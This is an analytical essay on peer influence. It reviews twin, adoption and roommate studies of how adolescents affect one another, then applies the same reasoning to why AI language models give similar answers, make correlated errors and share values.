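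Sacerdote relies partly on *Sibling, peer, neighbor, and schoolmate correlations* (Duncan, Boisjoly and Kathleen Harris, 2001), which used nationally representative data on American adolescents to compare how alike different pairs were in achievement and delinquency. Siblings were the most alike, especially identical twins. Best friends were no more alike than most siblings, but much more alike than neighbours or children in the same school year, who had little in common. Since people choose friends who resemble them, influence can account for only part of the similarity between best friends. The low correlations among schoolmates also suggest that most schools do not give their students a distinctive level of achievement or delinquency. Cliques could still have strong norms, because those within one school may push their members in different directions.

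The adoption study also has weaknesses. Only about a third of the parents in the main mailing responded, although Sacerdote found no sign that their children had turned out differently from others. Parents also answered for their children. Their answers about schooling agreed closely with those of the children Sacerdote surveyed separately, but the correlation for drinking was only 0.48. Adoptees were 19 percentage points more likely to drink if their adoptive mothers did, and some of that difference could come from parents who assumed that their children were like them.

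### Loehlin's test

Loehlin (1997), in *A Test of J. R. Harris's Theory of Peer Influences on Personality*, tested directly whether twins who had more friends in common were also more alike. He compared the scores of 839 pairs of late-adolescent twins from the National Merit twin study on a personality inventory and a scholarship test. He also compared the effect of shared friends with the effect of similar treatment by parents.

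Twins who share friends may be alike because twins who are already alike choose the same friends. Comparing identical with fraternal pairs helps to separate this from the influence of friends. Some fraternal pairs are genetically more alike than others, and may share both friends and traits for that reason. Identical twins have the same genes as each other, so if the identical pairs with more friends in common are still more alike, genes cannot explain the difference.

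Several of Loehlin's results were consistent with Harris's theory, but the effects were not strong. His later work on drinking, with the same sample, is less favourable to the theory. According to Wills and Carey's *Adolescent Peer Choice and Cigarette Smoking* (2013), he found that twins with more friends in common drank more alike, but only if they were fraternal. Wills and Carey found the same for smoking. We would expect this if genetic similarity leads twins to both the same friends and the same habits. If friends caused the similarity, it should have appeared in identical twins too.

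These results are evidence against a strong influence of friends, but they do not directly test Harris's theory, which is about social categories. Twins with the same friends may even be compared with each other more, which according to Harris's theory would make them differ.

### The objections of Vandell and Collins

Developmental psychologists also questioned whether Harris had ruled out parental influence. Vandell (2000), in *Parents, Peer Groups, and Other Socializing Influences*, found serious limitations in the evidence against parental influence and in the evidence for peer group influence. She thought the research better fit a model in which parents, peers and others all socialize children.

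Vandell pointed out that a correlation between parenting and children's behaviour might have other causes, but that this does not prove parents have no effect. Harris conceded this but argued that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in parental influence. Much of the evidence for that influence was poor. In one common design, adolescents described both their parents' behaviour and their own. When another team also asked the parents, the two behaviours correlated if the same person described both, but hardly at all if a parent described one and the adolescent described the other.

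By the same standard, though, Harris's claim about peers and personality also remains unproved.

Collins, Maccoby, Steinberg and colleagues (2000), in *Contemporary research on parenting*, raised a different problem, which is that the same parenting may affect children differently depending on their genes. Suppose strict parents make timid children bolder and bold children more timid. Strictness would then change every child but have no effect on average, and unrelated children in the same strict home would grow no more alike. Researchers would find no effect of shared environment even though the parents mattered.

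Harris replied that such interactions cannot explain why identical twins differ, because identical twins have the same genes. She is right, but parents could still have an effect. Two timid identical twins with strict parents would both become bolder, which would make them more alike than fraternal twins, and the effect would appear as genetic in the formulas.

Her other replies are stronger. Researchers in one adoption study made hundreds of comparisons and found about as many interactions as chance would produce. The interactions that others have reported often fail to replicate. Those that do replicate, in studies of crime, schizophrenia and alcoholism, come from comparing good homes with bad ones. Such homes are usually in different neighbourhoods, so the parents may not be responsible.

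### Influences that everyone receives

All of these figures describe differences between people, so they cannot reveal an influence that everyone in the sample shares. Suppose every child in a town learns the local accent from other children. Peers have then determined how all of them speak, but their accents don't differ, so there is no variance to divide. Adding ten points to everyone's test score likewise raises the average without changing the variance.

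Now suppose a researcher studies twins from ten towns, each with its own accent. The twins in each pair share an accent, whether identical or fraternal, so both correlations are 1. The formulas give zero for genes and 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 for shared environment. Parents contributed nothing to accent in this example, but a careless reader might conclude from this result that they determine it. The children and their peers are the same as before, and only the sample has changed.

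The Korean adoptees are a real example of this. Caplan notes that growing up in America had a massive effect on whether they spoke English or Korean, but the study could not detect this because all of them grew up in America. Eleanor Maccoby (2000), one of Collins's co-authors, made the related point that heritability varies from one sample to another.

Most of the samples also cover a limited range of homes. Less than 6% of the studies that Polderman and colleagues collected came from Asia, Africa and South America combined. Holt approved only families that passed a home assessment and a criminal background check, and families with incomes below $10,000 were less common among them than in the general population. A very bad home or peer group could do great harm without adding much to these averages.

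### Whether peers outweigh parents

There is little support for the claim that peers influence personality differences more than parents do. Sharing a home makes people hardly any more alike in personality, but sharing friends did not make Loehlin's twins much more alike either. A child's status among peers could still explain a large part of the remaining differences, as could chance.

Harris's claim about socialization holds up better, mainly because twin and adoption studies barely test it. A norm that all children acquire from one another does not add to the variance among them, so a small estimate for shared environment is no evidence against the claim. The case for it still depends on accents and other evidence from children whose homes differ from those of their peers.

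Shared environment does seem to matter for values, drinking and smoking, but siblings usually share both their parents and their neighbourhood, and the formulas cannot separate the two. One way to separate them is to change people's peers but not their families. Shan and Zölitz (2023), in *Peers Affect Personality Development*, did this with university students in randomly assigned study groups, and found that conscientiousness spread between group members but extraversion did not.

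## How much adolescents change one another

Teenagers resemble their friends in how much they smoke, drink and study. Shan and Zölitz could treat growing resemblance among their students as a sign of influence because the students had been grouped at random. But most adolescents choose their friends, so researchers have to work out how much of the resemblance comes from influence.

### Why resemblance does not show influence

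If two friends both drink heavily, one may have led the other to drink. They may also have become friends because they both drank, which is selection, or they may both live near a shop that sells alcohol to minors, which is a common origin. *The role of whole network analysis in understanding health behaviours*, a systematic review, found selection in many studies of smoking, drinking and exercise.

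Two friends can also influence each other's drinking. Their similarity then reflects both effects, which researchers cannot separate using a single survey.

The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. However long they watched, an observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or something else moved both.

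Manski also distinguishes the effect of peers' behaviour from the effect of their characteristics. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) gives the example of a teenager deciding whether to drop out of school, who may be more likely to leave because many schoolmates are leaving or because many of them come from poor families. If dropping out encourages others to drop out, a programme that persuades some pupils to stay will indirectly keep others in school too, but it won't if only schoolmates' family background matters.

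Some common ways of measuring peer influence would show it whether or not it existed. In *The perils of peer effects*, Angrist (2014) illustrates the problem with his own family. He and his friends smoked a lot of marijuana in high school, while his youngest brother, who went to the same school ten years later, smoked much less, as did his brother's friends. Regressing each student's smoking on the average at their school can't test for peer influence, because the coefficient is exactly 1 whatever made the students smoke. If 60% of students smoke at one school and 20% at another, the average differs by 40 percentage points, and so does the chance that a randomly chosen student smokes.

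Researchers can leave each student out of the average, but common causes still make members of a group alike. Angrist cites a well-known 2007 study that found strong correlations in obesity between friends and took them as evidence that obesity spreads socially. Other researchers then found strong correlations between friends in acne, headaches and height, even though friends do not affect one another's height.

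The pattern of friendships can help separate the directions of influence. If I have never met my friend's friend, that person can affect me only through my friend. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin report in *Peer Effects in Networks* that this generally solves the reflection problem, but only if the friends share no unmeasured causes.

### The social multiplier

Influence between peers matters more for a whole group than for any one member, because each person's change affects the others and then comes back. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, describe this with a simple model. Let Aᵢ be how much person i does something, such as drinking, and let θᵢ stand for everything that affects it apart from peers. Then:

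Aᵢ = θᵢ + b × (average behaviour of the others in the group)

The coefficient b measures the strength of influence. If b is 0.5 and the others each start having two more drinks a week, person i has one more. To find the effect on the whole group, average both sides over all its members. The average of θᵢ is θ̄, and the average of everyone's "average of the others" is just the group average, Ā. So:

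Ā = θ̄ + bĀ, which gives Ā = θ̄ / (1 − b)

If b is between 0 and 1, anything that raises everyone's own inclination by one unit raises the group average by 1/(1 − b) units. This number, called the social multiplier, is 1.25 when b is 0.2 and 2 when b is 0.5.

Suppose alcohol becomes cheaper, and the lower price alone would lead each teenager to have one more drink a week. If b is 0.5, each responds to the others' extra drink by having another half, then to that half by having another quarter, and so on. The total increase approaches two drinks a week, a multiplier of two. Glaeser and colleagues note that large multipliers are unlikely unless b is at least about a third.

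The feedback occurs only if people respond to one another's behaviour. If they respond to something fixed, such as the education of their friends' parents, the effect stops after one round and the multiplier is 1 + b, or 1.5 instead of 2.

Researchers can estimate the multiplier by comparing how strongly a cause affects individuals with how strongly it affects groups. Glaeser and colleagues did this for age and crime and got multipliers of 1.7 for US counties, 2.8 for states and 8.2 for the whole country. A multiplier of 8.2 would require b to be about 0.88, and they say they don't necessarily believe influence is that strong. People who live in the same place are alike in ways the data don't record, which can inflate the estimate.

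Better data came from Dartmouth College, which assigns first-year students to rooms at random. Students who drank beer in high school were more likely to join a fraternity or sorority, and this relation was stronger across groups of students than across individuals. The multiplier, which is the ratio of the group relation to the individual one, was 1.4 for floors of about eight students and 2.2 for dormitories of about 28.

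Angrist doubts that these numbers reflect influence. There was no multiplier at the room level, and the larger estimates are very imprecise. The effect of beer drinking was 0.10 for individuals and 0.23 for dormitories, but the dormitory estimate has a standard error of 0.19, so the true multiplier could easily be 1. The algebra is sound, but we can't use it to determine how large b is in real groups.

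### Following adolescents over time

Researchers can reduce the problem of selection by measuring behaviour twice. They compare teenagers who drink equally at first and check whether those whose friends drink more are themselves drinking more a year later.

In 2021 Giletta and colleagues combined 60 studies of this kind, covering 47,423 young people with an average age of 12.5 at the start. They left out studies that relied on teenagers' descriptions of their friends, because people tend to assume their friends behave as they do. The behaviours included aggression, substance use, depression and schoolwork.

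Their estimate uses three correlations. Sorjonen, Nilsonne and Melin (2023), in *Distorted meta-analytic findings on peer influence*, give the averages from nearly all the same studies. Young people's behaviour correlated at 0.308 with that of their peers at the time and at 0.582 with their own later behaviour, while peers' earlier behaviour correlated at 0.254 with young people's later behaviour. The effect of peers, holding the young person's own starting point constant, is then:

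(0.254 − 0.308 × 0.582) / (1 − 0.308²) ≈ 0.08

If two teenagers start out the same but one has peers whose behaviour is one standard deviation higher than the other's peers, that teenager is expected to end up 0.08 standard deviations higher, which is a small effect. Giletta and colleagues found that the effect was similar across behaviours and ages, and larger over shorter periods.

Sorjonen and colleagues argue that even this small effect may be spurious, because measurements contain errors. If two teenagers report the same amount of drinking but one has friends who drink far more, that teenager has probably under-reported or the other has over-reported, since friends tend to be alike. These errors will tend to shrink at the next survey, so the teenager with the heavy-drinking friends will appear to have increased their drinking relative to the other, even if neither has changed.

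In a simulation of 100,000 people, peers had no influence on one another's drinking, but a common cause, such as the availability of drugs or alcohol, affected both a person's drinking and their peers'. The usual method still gave a peer effect of 0.13, larger than its estimate from the real data.

They then ran two checks on the real studies:

- They reversed time, and asked whether peers' behaviour was related to a teenager's *earlier* behaviour among teenagers who ended up the same. If peers had pulled them upward, those with high-scoring peers should have started lower. In fact they started higher, with a coefficient of 0.167.
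- They looked at the simple change from one survey to the next. Influence should have made teenagers with high-scoring peers increase more than others. They increased slightly less, with a coefficient of −0.055.

These results are what we would expect if measurement error had produced the whole effect, but they do not rule out real influence. All three coefficients come from the same three correlations, and real influence could also produce those correlations if teenagers' behaviour tends to drift back toward the average. For example, a boy whose heavy drinking was partly a phase may cut down, but less than he would have with sober friends. Sorjonen and colleagues accept that peer influence may exist, but argue that observing people at two times, without changing anything, may never be enough to prove it.

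### Modelling friendship and behaviour together

A more elaborate method estimates selection and influence at once. Researchers survey everyone in a school year at least twice, asking how they behave and who their friends are. They then fit a model that assumes students make many small changes between surveys, each time adding or dropping one friend or moving one step on a scale of behaviour. One part of the model describes how students' behaviour affects their choice of friends, and another describes how friends affect behaviour.

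*Peer influence in adolescent drinking behavior* (Ivaniushina and Titkova, 2021) combined 26 articles that applied this method to drinking among 11- to 19-year-olds. The original researchers measured influence in three ways, so Ivaniushina and Titkova analysed each separately. The table converts their results to odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The rows use different units, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

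| What the model measures | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: becoming more like friends on average | 3.6 | 1.04 to 12 |
| Influence: becoming more like friends, with each friend adding to the effect | 1.6 | 1.55 to 1.62 |
| Influence: drinking more when friends' average is higher | 2.0 | 0.99 to 4.1 |
| Selection: befriending people who drink a similar amount | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

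All the estimates are positive, but two of the three intervals for influence run from practically nothing to a very large effect. The third is narrower, but it is based on only five articles. One additional friend who drinks more than a teenager does raises by about 13% the odds that the teenager will drink more. Selection is similar in size. A teenager's odds of befriending someone who drinks the same amount are about 13% higher than the odds of befriending someone one step away on the drinking scale.

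The evidence is also fairly narrow. Of the 26 articles, eight use the same American survey, which began in the 1990s, and five use another. All 26 cover only friends at school. However, a separate meta-analysis of delinquency found an effect almost exactly the same size as the one in the first row.

Ivaniushina and Titkova think the method separates influence from selection accurately. Sorjonen and colleagues are less sure. When they gave a network model simulated data in which friends did not affect one another, it still estimated a statistically significant influence. They call this result preliminary, but it suggests that a more complicated model may not remove the basic problem.

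### Roommates assigned by chance

Selection is not a problem when someone other than the students decides who meets whom. Most evidence from such assignments comes from colleges, so it is about young adults. They may resist influence better than younger adolescents do, although roommates also have an unusual amount of contact.

To assign roommates, Dartmouth sorts new students by sex and by their answers to four questions about habits such as smoking and staying up late, then shuffles the forms by hand. *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (Sacerdote, 2001) compared 1,589 of these students with their roommates. Roommates' test scores from before college were unrelated, as expected if they were paired by chance.

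Roommates had the clearest effect on social life. About half of all students joined a fraternity or sorority, and a student was 8 percentage points more likely to join if a first-year roommate did. When both students in a two-person room joined one, they chose the same house 27% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. Students could not join until their second year, when only 16% still had any of the same roommates, so the influence outlasted the shared room. Other students in the dormitory also had an effect.

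Roommates had no effect on each other's choice of subject. In 13% of pairs both students chose the humanities, while chance alone would produce about 12%. Roommates also had no significant effect on whether a student played on a college sports team.

The results for grades are harder to interpret. If a student's roommate had grades one standard deviation higher, the student's own first-year grade point average was about 0.05 higher on a 4-point scale. By the final year, the relation had disappeared. Sacerdote took the first-year relation as a sign of influence, but something that affected both roommates, such as a noisy room, could also have produced it. However, he found no similar relation between a student and a randomly chosen person on the same floor.

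Angrist reanalysed the data using high school test scores, which sharing a room could not have affected. An extra 100 points on a student's own test predicted a grade average 0.11 higher, but the roommate's score predicted no difference. He concludes that common causes probably explain why roommates' grades are correlated. However, a roommate's study habits could matter even if the roommate's ability does not, and test scores measure habits poorly.

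Kremer and Levy (2008), in *Peer Effects and Alcohol Use among College Students*, avoid this difficulty by looking at a drinking habit that students had before they met. They studied a large state university that assigned roommates by lottery. Men whose roommates had drunk alcohol in the year before college had grade averages a quarter of a point lower than men whose roommates had not. The effect lasted into the second year and may have grown.

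This is much stronger evidence of influence than the correlation in grades at Dartmouth, because events in the room cannot have caused drinking before college. It still doesn't show that drinking itself was responsible, since students who drink may differ in other ways, such as how late they stay up. Kremer and Levy found no effect of roommates' drinking on women's grades, and no effect of roommates' high school grades, test scores or family background. They think this fits the idea that peers change what students want to do more than what they can do.

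### Groups designed to help weak students

If some peers help and others harm, it should be possible to improve results by rearranging groups. At Dartmouth, students with the weakest academic records did better with a roommate from the top quarter than with one from the bottom quarter, while students in the middle seemed unaffected. *Peer Effects in Higher Education* (Winston and Zimmerman, 2003) found a different pattern at two of three colleges, where students in the middle did somewhat worse with a low-scoring roommate.

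Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy*, tried such a rearrangement at the United States Air Force Academy. They used data on earlier students to estimate which mix of peers would most help the weakest students. Then they placed half of the new students in groups based on those estimates and compared them with the rest.

The weakest students in the designed groups did worse than those in the ordinary groups. Carrell and colleagues found that the designed groups had split into smaller groups of similar students, so the weak students were near their intended peers but did not spend their time with them.

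So selection continues inside a group after someone assigns people to it, and it can undo the plan. The failure also illustrates Khosrowi's concern about predicting the effects of changes that nobody has made yet. The earlier estimates may have described the earlier groups correctly, but people in the new groups socialized differently.

### An experiment on norms in 56 schools

*Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2016) tested whether a few students in American middle schools could change what their whole school regards as normal. The study is closer to Harris's theory than studies of roommates are, and its students were younger adolescents.

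Researchers mapped the social networks of 56 schools with 24,191 students, then randomly chose some of the schools for a programme against bullying and other conflict. In each of those schools, they randomly selected a group of 20 to 32 students and encouraged them to take a public stand against it. Over the year, the schools with the programme had 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict between students than the schools without it.

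Schools were chosen at random to take part, so neither selection nor a common origin can explain the difference. Adults ran the programme, though, and their presence might have reduced conflict or made staff less inclined to report it. But among the participating schools, the effect was larger where the randomly selected students included more who attracted a lot of attention from their schoolmates. Adults were present in all of these schools, so the difference between them suggests that students were passing the norm on. Other students also came to see conflict as less normal when these well-connected students had taken a stand against it.

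The 30% reduction in the experiment can't be compared directly with the 0.08 from the longitudinal studies, because they measure different things. The 0.08 measures how much teenagers in ordinary circumstances come to differ from one another because their peers differ. In the experiment, a whole school changed together. A norm that everyone in a group adopts adds little to the differences among its members, just as a shared local accent adds little to the differences measured in a twin study. Peer influence could therefore change a school a lot even if it explains little of why one pupil differs from another.

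### Which behaviours move, and for how long

Joining a fraternity and going out drinking are things people do together, so a friend's invitation is a reason to take part. Few people choose a degree subject to be with friends. This could explain why roommates affected fraternity membership more than they affected academic choices, though it is only one reading of a small number of studies.

Smoking seems to follow the same pattern as drinking. *The influence of peer behavior as a function of social and cultural closeness* (2017) combined 75 longitudinal studies. Adolescents whose peers smoked had 1.96 times the odds of starting and, if they already smoked, 1.78 times the odds of continuing. These are associations over time, so the objections to longitudinal studies also apply to them.

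Friends may affect an adolescent's results in schoolwork without affecting how the adolescent thinks. *A short-term longitudinal study linking adolescents' metacognition, learning, and social friendship networks* used a network model to track both. Friends became more alike in their scores on a learning task, but not in how accurately they judged their own learning or how they used that judgement to decide what to study again.

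Some adolescents are also easier to influence than others. *Moderators of peer influence effects for adolescents' smoking and vaping norms*, a study of schools in Northern Ireland and Bogotá, found stronger influence among pupils who were more sociable, more helpful to others or more afraid of being judged badly, and among those at the centre of the school's network. Pupils with a greater need to belong were not clearly more open to influence. This counts slightly against any theory that explains peer influence mainly by the wish to belong, although Harris's theory is about identifying with a category, which is different from wanting to be liked.

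Experiments that expose adolescents to peers' opinions, feedback or company tend to find larger effects than surveys do. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025) covers 79 reports and reports an average effect of 0.47 standard deviations, with large differences between studies. These effects may not last, however, and laboratory studies of risk-taking with peers present measure only what people do at that moment.

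Few studies follow people long enough to show whether peer influence becomes permanent. The relation between roommates' grades at Dartmouth had disappeared by the final year. The effect of having a roommate who drank lasted into the second year of college, and the schools in the anti-conflict experiment changed for at least the year the programme ran. Fraternity membership usually lasted until graduation, but a student who joins a fraternity gains new peers, who may keep the behaviour going after the roommate has left. This evidence falls well short of supporting Harris's claim that what children take from their group stays with them into adulthood.

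## Why AI models resemble one another

AI models seldom choose whom they learn from, so selection matters less for them than it does for teenagers. Common origin matters more, because developers train models on much the same text and for much the same purposes. Even models that have never had contact often give similar answers. To show that agents influence one another, researchers first need to know how alike the agents would have been without contact.

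### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are when a request has no single right answer. They took 100 of these requests from real chatbot conversations, including one for a metaphor about time. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail, each of which answered every request 50 times. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. The score is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

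When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and used several identical phrases to describe an iPhone case. When models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues could not identify the cause, but suggested that developers might share data sources or train on text written by other models.

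The original study compared its scores only with those for pairs of answers to different requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same request would score higher no matter who wrote them, because they share a topic and often a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the original study's data. They picked out answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

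Some of the effect remains, because between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests. But both answers in each of those original pairs came from the same model, so the difference mainly shows that models repeat themselves. The lowest average scores for pairs from different models are about the same as those for pairs with different ideas.

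Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the similarity of answers depends on how the request is worded. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five tended to increase the measured diversity across 12 topics and 15 models. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

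### Comparison with people

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does the same may just be reflecting a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. They tried to collect some, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers they received.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models, and found the models' answers much more alike than the people's. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared models' answers to 390 requests in 13 languages with answers that several volunteers had already given. Answers from different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. Different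 models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque.

Models resemble one another more than people do, but the gap of 0.093 is far smaller than a comparison with unrelated texts would suggest. Part of the gap may come from style, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues found that length did not explain why one model's answers are so alike, but they did not report the same check for answers from different models.

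### Whether models are growing more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, models from different companies came to give more similar answers. The average distance between their answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from the Artificial Hivemind study, the distance fell less, from about 0.34 to 0.32.

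Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, reached a different conclusion by using 25 measures instead of one. They compared five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The distance between families fell by 10% on the usual embedding measure, but rose by 9.6% when they matched the answers sentence by sentence. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly, 14 showed the families moving apart. Meanwhile, each model became more repetitive on most measures.

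To compare the measures with one another, Qiu and colleagues used this score:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

Here D_inter is the average distance between different models' answers to the same request, D_intra is the average distance between one model's answers to it, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random. N is 1 if different models' answers are as alike as one model's repeated answers, and 0 if they are no more alike than random pairs. For overall meaning, N was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. N was only 0.12 for the phrases that open an answer and 0.10 for those that close it. Most random pairs answer different requests, so the score for meaning is high partly because the models were answering the same request. Even so, models' answers seem to differ much more in wording than in meaning.

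### Shared mistakes

Shared wrong answers are better evidence of why AI models are alike than shared correct answers, because there are usually several ways to be wrong. Two models that both give Paris as the capital of France may agree only because that answer is correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is again a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose them too.

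*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of AI models with those of people. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is only approximate because the human figures come from different questions, but the gap is wide.

Shared errors also make agreement among several models weaker evidence than it seems. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.4, that is 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families, judging whether one sentence follows from another, were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

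A shared developer explains only part of the resemblance. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points, and that sharing an architecture raised it by nearly 8 on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 when they judged other models' answers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open ones was only 0.07. Perhaps many of the few questions that strong models still get wrong are misleading or have a doubtful official answer, which would make their errors similar without any influence between them.

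### Similarity of values

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit, about matters such as careers and relationships. Each model chose between actions that expressed different values, such as security or benevolence, and its profile was the share of its choices that went to each of ten values. The correlation between any two models' profiles was at least 0.99, while the correlation between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

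This contrast exaggerates how uniform the models are. Two models can choose benevolence equally often but in different dilemmas. Each person's profile is also based on about 107 answers and each model's on thousands, so chance makes people's profiles vary more. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile, so some of the agreement may come from the dilemmas, if certain kinds of action are usually better advice.

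The gap between models and people looks much smaller when researchers count agreement on individual cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models gave the same ethical judgment 91% of the time, compared with 88% for human annotators, but the models and the people gave different moral grounds for their judgments. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) inferred how ten leading models rank five moral concerns from their choices between pairs of acts. All ten ranked sanctity last, and eight ranked respect for authority first.

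Models disagree more when a question forces a choice between two good things. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as doing exactly what a user asks and giving sound business advice. Twelve leading models responded in substantially different ways to over 70,000 of them. The requests were meant to provoke disagreement, so these results do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. But they show that models with nearly identical average profiles could still act differently in hard cases.

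The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same developer share values. Zhang and colleagues found clear differences between companies' models on most values. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, Gemini favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models questionnaires on personality and morals. Two Claude models had similar profiles, but the developer alone did not explain the overall pattern.

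A model's values also depend on its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Each scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The base models had the same leanings before they became reward models.

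Capability may matter too. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that more capable models have more similar preferences between possible outcomes, and suggests that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. But less capable models also chose less consistently, which would make them look less alike even if their underlying preferences were the same.

### Where the similarity could come from

At least five sources could make models alike before they have any contact:

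- **Overlapping web text.** Developers collect much of the same public writing, so their models learn the same facts, clichés and moral assumptions.
- **Text by other models.** Web pages now contain a lot of chatbot writing. A new model can learn from older ones this way even if its developer never intended it.
- **Distillation.** Two students of the same teacher may come to resemble each other as well as the teacher.
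- **Similar feedback data.** Developers reuse public collections of preferred and rejected answers, or use the same model to judge answers.
- **Similar training goals.** Most companies want a polite and helpful assistant that avoids giving offence, and may arrive at similar behaviour from different data.

Researchers do not know how much each source contributes. Patel and colleagues say their analysis cannot account for distillation, shared data or common training techniques. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, suggest that the similarity comes from pretraining. They varied the fine-tuning data and found that fine-tuning could reveal or strengthen a tendency to give similar answers, but could not create one. Prompting alone could also make base models converge much as finished assistants do.

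Later training may make models more similar. Qiu and colleagues followed two training pipelines and found that the embedding distance between the models fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference tuning. Both pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI, so their data may overlap more than two rival companies' data would.

Comparing existing models cannot settle why they resemble one another, because it cannot reveal the effect of web text that every developer uses. Similarly, a twin study cannot detect the influence of an accent that everyone shares.

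### What would count as influence

Suppose two agents, A and B, answer 100 yes-or-no questions about values and agree on 80 of them before any contact. They then work together for a week, reading each other's messages, and afterwards agree on 90.

The earlier test shows that at most 10 points of the 90% are new. Without it, a researcher might take the whole 90% as a sign of influence. Even those 10 points may not all come from contact, because both agents read the same project documents during the week, which could have moved them in the same direction. To check this, the researcher can copy A and B at the start and have the copies do the same work without seeing each other's messages.

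| Pair of agents | Questions on which they agree |
|---|---|
| Before the week | 80 |
| After the week, without contact | 84 |
| After the week, with contact | 90 |

The shared work accounts for 4 points, and contact accounts for 6 (90 − 84). Without contact, the agents would have disagreed on 16 questions, so contact removed 6 of 16 disagreements, or 38%.

With only 100 questions, the 6-point difference could also be due to chance. If the two pairs' results vary independently, the standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100), or about 4.7 points. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, it would be about 1.5 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The researcher must also word the questions identically each time, since rewording them can change how alike the models seem.

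Measuring agreement can miss some kinds of influence. If agent A says yes, agent B says no, and each adopts the other's answer, both have changed but they still disagree. Agents may also become more certain about something they already agreed on, which yes-or-no answers would not show. A better test compares each agent with its own copy, question by question, and measures how strongly it holds each view.

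### Copying a learner

Researchers who study adolescents have such trouble with the reflection problem because they cannot copy a fourteen-year-old and give the copy different friends. Identical twins come closest to copies, but their experiences diverge long before a study begins, and researchers can rarely choose the twins' friends.

A model's weights are a file, so researchers can copy them, change one thing that the copy learns from, and keep everything else the same. They can also repeat the training with only the random settings changed, to see how much of the difference between models is due to chance. In a twin study, chance is mixed in with every other influence that the twins do not share.

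Several experiments have already varied the source of the answers a model learns from. Bhatia and colleagues compared WildChat with Alpaca, but those datasets also contain different questions, which may partly explain why the models' stances differed. The experiment in which teachers with opposite political leanings answered the same ordinary questions comes closer to changing only the source of the answers.

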